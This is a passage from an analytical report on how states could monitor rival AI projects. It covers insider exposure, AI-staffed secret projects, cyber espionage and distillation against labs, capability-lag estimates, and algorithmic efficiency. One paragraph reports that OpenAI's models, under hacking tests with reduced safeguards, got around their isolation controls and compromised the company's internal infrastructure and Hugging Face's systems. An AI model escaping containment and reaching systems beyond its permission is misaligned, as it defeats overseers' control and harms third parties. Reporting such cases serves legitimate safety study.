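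It is also doubtful that each person's chance of exposing a project is independent, because everyone on it works under the same security rules and shares many loyalties and fears. Suppose that half of all secret projects are strict, with a 0.1% yearly chance of exposure per person, and half are lax, with a 1.9% chance. A strict project of 500 people then has a 39% chance of exposure within a year, and a lax one is almost certain to be exposed. The average is about 70%, rather than the 99% that would result if every person's chance were 1%. A rival looking for one particular project does not know which kind it faces, and a government with a great deal to hide would probably choose the strict kind.

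The formula also assumes that everyone on a project knows the secret, but a project can employ thousands of people of whom only a few dozen could explain its purpose. An electrician may know that a large data center exists but not what it is for, and an engineer may work on one component without seeing the whole.

Exposure also has to reach the rival and convince it. A worried employee might tell only a manager or a domestic regulator, and censors could suppress a story before it spread. If one exposure in five reached and convinced the rival, the effective rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% per person. The rival would then have a 63% chance of learning about a 500-person project within a year, and a chance of under 10% for a 50-person project.

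### When AI systems do the work

The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that automation could make an AI project much easier to keep secret. It considers an American company hiding rapid progress from the public, but the argument applies at least as well to a government hiding it from a rival. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers while the company moved its other researchers to ordinary projects, avoiding a suspicious wave of departures. AI workers cannot leave the building or meet a journalist, and their owner can read everything they write and erase their memories. Treating human researchers this way would be costly and would ruin their productivity.

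In the simple calculation, cutting the number of people who know from 500 to 10 reduces the yearly chance of exposure from 99% to about 10%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because people would still have to build the data centers, maintain the chips and guard the site. But these workers would mostly know that the site existed rather than what its AI systems were doing.

The essay considers several objections: the buildings would still be visible, companies need to raise money and attract customers, and foreign intelligence services might find out anyway. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible. One of its reviewers doubted that a company would reorganize itself so drastically against its employees' wishes. That doubt is reasonable for today's laboratories, but it applies less to a military project that starts out secret.

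Even if an employee spoke up, the public could easily dismiss the claim as hype after years of bold statements about AI. A commenter on the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal papers or records of an AI system doing research on its own. A foreign intelligence service would have more reason to fear a trap, but it might need less proof because it could check the person's job, ask technical questions and compare the answers with what it knew about the company's compute.

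AI makes it easier for human sources to fabricate intelligence. Mulligan warns that an agent who has lost access, or never had any, can use a language model to invent plausible reports and forge supporting documents. This could be a particular problem for reports about AI laboratories, because a false claim of a breakthrough might lead a nervous government to attack a harmless project.

Mulligan still expects human sources to become more important. One of his arguments is that AI will make satellite images and other technical intelligence cheap for everyone, so a country will gain an advantage only from what its competitors lack. That argument is less relevant to a state that mainly wants warning, because a photograph of a data center is just as informative when other countries have it too. His argument about deception is more useful. If a government used AI to produce ten fake phone calls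 for every real one, interception alone could become worthless, but a person inside might know which calls had taken place. Human sources may also know what leaders intend, which might not be written down.

He accepts that human intelligence will be less useful overall if fewer people have access to the secrets. Each remaining insider would matter more, but a foreign service would have fewer of them to find, and their employer would have fewer to watch. The AI workers would leave a different kind of evidence, because their owner can store everything they read and write. A spy who broke into those records might learn more than any single employee knew.

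## Cyber espionage against AI laboratories

Hackers who get into a laboratory's network can read its records without recruiting anyone who works there. How much they learn depends on which systems they get into, because the laboratory may store its chat messages, experiment records, code, test results and model weights separately.

### What each kind of access would reveal

| Material | What it reveals | Does it show how close the laboratory is? | How quickly it goes stale |
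|---|---|---|---|
| Staff messages | Plans, deadlines, setbacks, who works on what | Fairly well, if the spy keeps reading | Weeks |
| Experiment logs | The compute, settings and results of each run | Well, especially the rate of progress | Weeks to months |
| Evaluation results | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | Best of all for current ability | When the next model arrives |
| Source code | Methods for training and running models | Poorly on its own | Months or longer |
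| Model weights | What one particular model can do | Very well for that model, poorly for its successor | When the next model arrives, though the weights stay usable |

These lifetimes are rough guesses, but leading laboratories now release new models every few months, which limits how long any of this stays current.

A spy who obtained evaluation results could compare an unreleased model with the best public one. If the laboratory had tested the model's ability to do AI research, the scores would be direct evidence about whether an intelligence recursion was near. The spy would still need to know how the laboratory ran the tests to interpret the scores, and further training could soon raise them.

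Experiment logs are better for judging the rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory needed 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score in March and only 400 in September. Its algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.5 in six months, a change that could not be seen by satellite. Employees' messages help explain such numbers. If an engineer mentions that a spectacular result came from a faulty test, that could save a foreign government from a false alarm. But employees also joke, exaggerate and argue, so an analyst could find support for almost any view by selecting a few messages.

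Stolen model weights are more useful for running the model than for tracking a rival's progress. Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee that stolen weights reproduce a model's full capabilities without the cost of training, while stolen methods often take considerable extra work to use. Once the laboratory trains a better model, the old weights no longer show how advanced the laboratory is, but the thief can still run them.

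A state that wants warning of a rival's AI progress needs continued access to the laboratory's systems, and each extra month gives the laboratory another chance to discover the intruder. The state would also need to read what it collects faster during an intelligence recursion. If research sped up tenfold, as in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, results that would normally stay current for ten weeks would be out of date in one.

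Laboratories probably guard their model weights more closely than the records most useful for monitoring. Mahmood quotes a 2023 estimate by Anthropic's head of security that protecting the weights took up almost half of the job. Methods are harder to protect because many engineers, researchers and support staff need them, and the same is probably true of test results.

### How well the laboratories are defended

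The usual measure of how well a lab protects its model weights is a five-level scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Level 1 protects against hobbyists and untargeted attacks. Level 5 would protect against the world's best espionage organizations, which have 1,000 people or more and can spend years on one operation. They can combine hacking with recruited insiders, tampered hardware and analysis of a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

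OpenAI and Anthropic are still well short of that. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both companies, which two people familiar with the matter said were at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The scale covers only model weights, so the defenses around messages and test results could be weaker. No comparable ratings of Chinese laboratories appear to be public.

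AI is also making attacks easier. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that someone in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a more serious case. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They presumably had an easier start than a foreign hacker would, since OpenAI was already running them on its own computers. OpenAI argues that AI can give defenders an advantage for now, but expects it to be brief.

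### Claims that China is already inside

In April 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) made the strongest public claim about Chinese access, that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, added that China might at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

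They based this on a year of research and more than 100 interviews, including with laboratory staff, intelligence professionals and people who had run government hacking operations. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything the company did.

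National security officials and data center operators also told the brothers that attackers had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* does not name the company or the attackers. In another case, attackers targeted a component whose failure would have shut down a similar site for months.

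The public evidence is much weaker than the claim. Harris and Harris cite incidents including Linwei Ding's thefts from Google, deceptive emails that Chinese hackers sent to OpenAI employees, and the theft of a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' encrypted data. These show that China sometimes succeeds in breaking into American technology companies, but not that it has penetrated every AI laboratory. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS pointed out that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable, which makes the brothers' claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. Mahmood repeated the claim about stolen weights to Congress a year later, but he cited Gladstone, so his testimony is not a second source.

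There is also some indirect evidence against regular theft of model weights. Chinese companies put great effort into copying American models through the models' public services, which would be much less necessary if they already had the weights. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights to itself, and a company that used them commercially would risk exposure.

### Copying a model through its answers

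Developers routinely train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. The answers are more useful if they include the original model's step-by-step reasoning, so American companies try to hide much of it and their competitors try to extract it.

On September 8, 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned about companies that distill a rival's model without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They judged that the Chinese government was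 probably aware of it, which is a weaker accusation than saying the government directed it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the extracted data.

In their warning, the agencies state that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have had later versions of R1 and V3 in mind.

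The laboratories have published more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers, according to Just Security. By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them:

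| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's 1.6 million, though its total was less than a tenth as large. The totals also don't measure how much new training data each company obtained. Z.ai used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected, and Moonshot sent some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model.

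China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes no reply from the ministry on fraudulent accounts. The American agencies also accept that distillation itself is legitimate, but object to the unauthorized access and the scale.

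Distillation is a poor way to monitor a rival. It can transfer much of a released model's ability, but it reveals little about what the laboratory has not released and does not show how much better the private models are. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is available to the general public. A company using distillation might also measure the public model incorrectly, because the NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to alter their models' responses subtly when they suspect distillation.

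A company whose model is being copied can learn a good deal about the copiers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts*. Alibaba used Claude for research on new model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including a Chinese technology company's documents with the full specifications and strategic objectives of a flagship AI program, which an American intelligence service might have spent years trying to get. But a secret state project would have good reason to keep its work off an American company's servers, so such monitoring mainly reveals what commercial laboratories are doing.

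### Why a target cannot tell monitoring from theft

Unlike a satellite photographing a data center, a hacker who reads about a laboratory's new training method steals it in the process. The same access may also let the hacker copy model weights or damage the research.

Harris and Harris describe how espionage could lead to sabotage. National security professionals told them of a "very real possibility" that China would notice an American laboratory getting close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, then quietly sabotage the laboratory and let Chinese companies finish the project. If the laboratory discovered the hackers while they were still only spying, it could not reliably tell whether they also planned sabotage.

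China has reason for the same suspicion. In 2014 The New York Times reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military. It also planned to conduct surveillance and, if the president ordered them, cyberattacks through equipment that Huawei sold abroad. The White House said it did not give intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security accused the United States of hacking Huawei's servers since 2009. Huawei now designs China's leading AI chips, so Beijing would probably not believe that American hackers in its computers were only observing.

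Chinese accusations about AI laboratories themselves are less specific. When attacks disrupted DeepSeek's service in January 2025, Chinese state media reported that the attacks came from American internet addresses. An address does not identify the attacker, and disrupting a service is different from spying on it.

A state that read a rival lab's test results but left the model weights alone would have trouble showing its restraint. The target would have to discover the intrusion and then trust its own records of what the intruder had touched, which a skilled intruder might have altered. Even then, the intruder could come back for the weights later. A cautious government would probably assume that the intruder had stolen everything within reach.

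### Security that also hides progress

Better security would make theft harder, but it would also make a laboratory's progress harder for a rival to judge. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If Washington succeeded in securing them, China would lose one of its few ways of learning what an unreleased American model can do. Unable to check, Chinese leaders might then miss a dangerous project or assume that a harmless one was dangerous.

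Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory work does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. A laboratory could put its weights behind level 5 defenses and keep its messages and many of its test results on ordinary office systems. A rival that broke into those systems could follow the laboratory's progress even if it could not steal the finished model.

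Leaving some of a laboratory's systems weakly defended so that a rival can observe its progress would work less well in practice than in theory. Methods and code would remain exposed, and a rival with enough chips could use them to build its own model. Hackers could also use a weakly defended system to reach a better defended one, so no sensible security team would leave one open, even if governments were willing to tolerate some spying for the sake of stability.

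Cost and competition currently do more than any such policy to keep laboratories visible to rivals. Stronger security could be very costly for the companies, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, guessed that the company's leaders feared falling behind in the race if they tightened security.

A laboratory could publish the test results of its unreleased models, but a rival would suspect it of leaving out the most alarming results. Stolen results are more convincing because the laboratory did not choose to show them, but a laboratory that discovered an intruder could plant false ones.

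Automated research would make it harder for a laboratory to protect its model weights without also hiding its progress from rivals. Much of the evidence of that progress now passes through the messages and documents of hundreds of employees. If AI systems did most of the work, their records could stay in the same data centers as the weights, behind the same defenses.

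## Judging hidden capability from the models and papers a rival releases

Outsiders can also judge a laboratory by what it publishes, without recruiting informants or breaking into its systems. They test its released models and work out how long ago the leading country had equally good ones. Then they add an allowance for anything stronger that the laboratory has not released. Papers and job postings can help them estimate this allowance, since a paper describes methods that already work and a posting may indicate what the laboratory plans to build next.

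Analysts learn less from counting papers. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) lists Tsinghua University first in the world for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with 643 between 2021 and 2024. Such counts help show where China's researchers are, but not which laboratory is about to release a frontier model.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to its parent agency, NIST. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It adapted a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

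p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. If V4 Pro had a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 78%.

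Epoch AI uses its own index, which also combines many tests. For each day, it calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest lag was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

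The same rule applies to Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6. American models had passed that level on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. But its uncertainty interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would mean a lag of more than eight months, while one at the top would make it as good as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this range implies, because some of the same errors would affect the American scores too.

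Other assessments cover particular models or skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the model, released in June, to American models from the previous December and February. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' cyberattack skills. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) instead gives a broad range for Chinese AI as a whole.

| Assessment | What it compared | Lag |
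|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills | About 4 months |
| AISI, reported by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
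| CNAS, 2026 | Chinese AI in general | 3 to 12 months |

Part of the spread comes from how analysts define the lag. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American match. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, between GPT-5 from August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 from November. Its lag was about eight months or about five, depending on which of the two an analyst compared it with. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's models and compare the lines.

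The choice of tests matters even more. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was as good as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, partly because it included private tests, whose questions a developer is less likely to have used in training. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, though outsiders cannot check the private tests. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

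News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, also as a record low. These figures can't all come from the same measure, since 6% would not have been a record low after 2.7%. A percentage also depends heavily on how hard the test is. GLM-5.2 was less than one point behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one mathematics test but 38 points behind on the private programming test.

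The gap may have widened since the summer. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, with 57 points. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur writing on the news site ifeng, reported that by early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with 47 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in late October, adding harder research and software tasks and more private questions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth under the old tests. Much of the fall therefore reflects the new tests rather than a sudden change in Chinese AI. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag could reach nine months.

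### Whether R1 should have been a surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by about $593 billion in one day. The episode is a useful test of whether analysts could have used public information to predict such a model.

A lot was already known about DeepSeek. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces its success to High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that owns it. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the most advanced AI chips at the time, and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. The only other Chinese companies with that many chips were four large technology companies. In 2023 the founder, Liang Wenfeng, told interviewers how the fund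 had built up its compute and said DeepSeek had enough compute and money to pursue artificial general intelligence. DeepSeek published papers on its V2 model in May 2024 and V3 in December, describing ways to get more out of limited hardware.

AI Frontiers suggests that R1 may have surprised American intelligence agencies. It quotes an article in The Cipher Brief, which noted that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers had said they were surprised. The article inferred that the agencies had not done enough research to warn them.

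CSIS argues that the performance and cost of DeepSeek's R1 followed existing trends. Developers had been getting more capability from the same compute for over a decade, and DeepSeek's models were broadly comparable to the best American models from mid-2024. CSIS was surprised only that the advance came from a Chinese laboratory, whose technical team had apparently trained almost entirely in China. American companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques without publishing them, but other techniques were new.

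Both views can be right. The trend implied that someone would soon build a model like R1 cheaply, but a useful warning would have had to name DeepSeek. That was difficult because China had 302 registered generative AI services in January 2025, according to Recorded Future, too many to follow closely. But only five Chinese companies had owned 10,000 A100s in 2022, and an analyst who had also read the V2 paper would have had good reason to put DeepSeek near the top of a watch list.

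There is little evidence that the agencies failed to warn anyone. Officials can be surprised by something their own analysts have reported, and such reports would probably be secret. Public shock is also weak evidence of a failure to warn. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described another Chinese surprise in July 2026, even though CAISI had judged a previous Moonshot model the most capable in China eight months earlier. It is fairer to say that enough was public to justify watching DeepSeek closely, and that many influential people had not noticed.

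Even after R1's release, outsiders could not agree on how much compute DeepSeek had. Its V3 paper reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. A cluster of 10,000 H800s could have completed that training in less than 12 days. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 60,000 AI chips, including 10,000 H100s, which no Chinese company could have bought legally. Outsiders could therefore infer little about the size of the whole project from the published training run.

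### Why releases are a weak signal

Tests of released models measure the lag between releases. A state worried about a secret project needs the lag between the best models each country has:

actual lag = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

The lag between Chinese and American releases can differ from the actual lag, because laboratories may wait different lengths of time between first having a model and releasing it. Suppose Chinese releases are seven months behind American ones, American laboratories wait three months to release a model, and Chinese laboratories wait one. The actual lag is then nine months. If the Chinese laboratories waited six months instead, it would be four. This calculation doesn't help with models that a laboratory never releases, and a covert project would presumably build such models.

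American laboratories already have unreleased models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an August report in which Anthropic disclosed a model that only its own staff would use and that was "somewhat more capable" than the restricted Mythos 5. Google DeepMind announced an AI mathematician in May 2026, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased.

CAISI's tests of Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, show how much a rival could miss by looking only at public models. On the private programming test, Mythos Preview scored 80% and Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 61%. A rival who judged Anthropic by Opus 4.8 would have underestimated it badly, but one who tested every American company's models would have found that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview, at 78%. The gap between those two was larger on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, where Mythos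 Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

A delay also hides more if progress is speeding up. Qi cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a three-month delay would hide as much progress as nearly six months did at the old pace. METR based its estimate partly on internal data and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, sources a foreign government would not normally have.

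Test scores can make a model look better or worse than it is. Developers have commercial reasons to choose flattering tests. Z.ai's market value, for example, rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Evaluators can also get low scores by using a model badly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also tested leading American models with some of their safeguards turned off, so refusals wouldn't lower their scores. A Chinese evaluator probably couldn't arrange that and might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

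A government that feared sabotage would have a reason to make its AI look weak. AI Frontiers argues that it would be rational for China to spread false information that understated its progress. China could also keep its best model secret without lying about the ones it releases. Companies that need customers and investors have the opposite incentive, so a secret state project is more likely to understate its progress than Moonshot or Z.ai. Released models are therefore good evidence of the least a country can do, but poor evidence of the most it can do.

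### Whether Chinese laboratories will stay open

American evaluators learn much more when a Chinese laboratory publishes its model's weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it never had to send its private test questions to Z.ai. But Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluated it. They could run only some of their cyber tests and based K3's overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks.

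In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. A general ranking would not have shown this gap. Artificial Analysis had ranked K3 third in the world overall only a week earlier.

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The K3 assessment took seven days, and the GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after that model came out. The deadline would be harder to meet if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

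So far, rival labs have not broadly retreated from openness. DeepSeek was still posting new weights in the summer of 2026, as Willison (2026) noted, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of releasing the model. Alibaba has been more selective. Epoch AI lists its Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Outsiders can still test these models, but they have to send their questions to Alibaba and cannot examine the weights.

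The Chinese government may soon have more control over what companies release. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne. The draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and it does not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. ChinaTalk reported that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

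The draft would therefore leave foreign analysts with everything they already have and still let them test many new models online. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. But licensing could also let Beijing delay or stop the release of a model's weights. If it delayed every release by three months without analysts knowing, they would think China was three months further behind than it was. That would be a large error, since most estimates of the lag are between four and eight months.

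## Why algorithmic breakthroughs and software-only acceleration leave few outside signs

A laboratory can make its AI more capable without adding a single chip, by finding methods that get more out of the chips it has. Researchers combine chips and methods in one quantity, called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory with 100,000 H100-equivalents finds a way to get the same results from half as much computation, its effective compute doubles, as if it had bought another 100,000.

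Outsiders can observe only the physical compute, through sales records, buildings and cooling equipment. A better training method is a change to a computer program, so it requires no construction. It may not alter a data center's electricity use either, because a developer with a more efficient method will usually train a better model rather than switch chips off.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and comparing how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach it. In 2024, Epoch AI analyzed hundreds of past language models and estimated that efficiency had doubled about every eight months, or grown 2.8-fold a year. It put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold.

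Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

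Most of the missing gain appeared only at larger scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 1/8 as much compute as the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350 times. For all improvements over the period, they estimated a gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year, but less than 100 times for very small models. They ran their experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters (weights), so the figures for large models depend heavily on the extrapolation. Their work also stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

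If methods improve equally at every scale, as forecasters often assume, a small hidden project benefits as much as the largest laboratory. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with the most compute benefit most. But the models in their experiments were far smaller than those an intelligence service would worry about. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 30% of its peak speed, could do the computation of their 2023 reference model in little more than an hour, so it would get most of the benefit of the methods they studied. It might not benefit from a future method that worked only at the scale of the largest training runs, and it would have trouble discovering one, because such a method can look unimpressive in small tests.

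Progress may also have sped up since 2023. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent estimate that better software alone doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, which is about a 6.3-fold increase each year.

Small differences in the yearly rate of efficiency growth have large effects. Suppose a project needs 1 million H100-equivalents today. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the same project needs 1,000,000 ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

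| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the rate | H100-equivalents needed after three years | Years until 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 times | Estimate used by Chan and colleagues | 3,900 | 2.5 |
| 3 times | Round number | 37,000 | 4.2 |
| 2.8 times | Epoch AI, 2024 | 44,000 | 4.4 |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 108,000 | 6.2 |
| 1.5 times | Slower case | 296,000 | 11.4 |

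The last column uses 10,000 because satellites may start to miss sites below about that size. More efficient chips would shorten these times. If compute per watt also grew by a factor of 1.43 each year, the project would fit into a 10-megawatt site after about three years at the threefold rate, and after about four at Gundlach and colleagues' rate.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this trend threatens some kinds of monitoring much more than others. Finding hidden sites becomes impractical first, because the sites get smaller and more buildings resemble them. Inspectors can still watch declared chips no matter how little compute a dangerous project needs, and they can still track new chips from the few factories that make them.

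However, the table assumes that the project's goal stays the same. Three years from now, a hidden project with 37,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes a million today, but the leading laboratories would have moved on by then. If the goal is dangerous in itself, such as designing a weapon, the project is a threat even if it lags behind them. If the goal is to overtake a rival, the project has to compete with laboratories that have similar methods and many more chips. A state that wanted a decisive lead would therefore have good reason to use its largest data centers.

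### How automated research could speed itself up

Software-only acceleration is faster AI progress that comes from better methods and automated research, without additional chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) describes the process as a loop. AI systems that can do all of a laboratory's research find better methods, which let the laboratory run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. These AI researchers then find further improvements.

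Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a laboratory that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory has learned enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, or one and a half times as many.

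| AI researchers at work | Papers needed, harder case | Time taken | Papers needed, easier case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows in the first because the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, and it speeds up in the second because the workforce grows faster than that work does.

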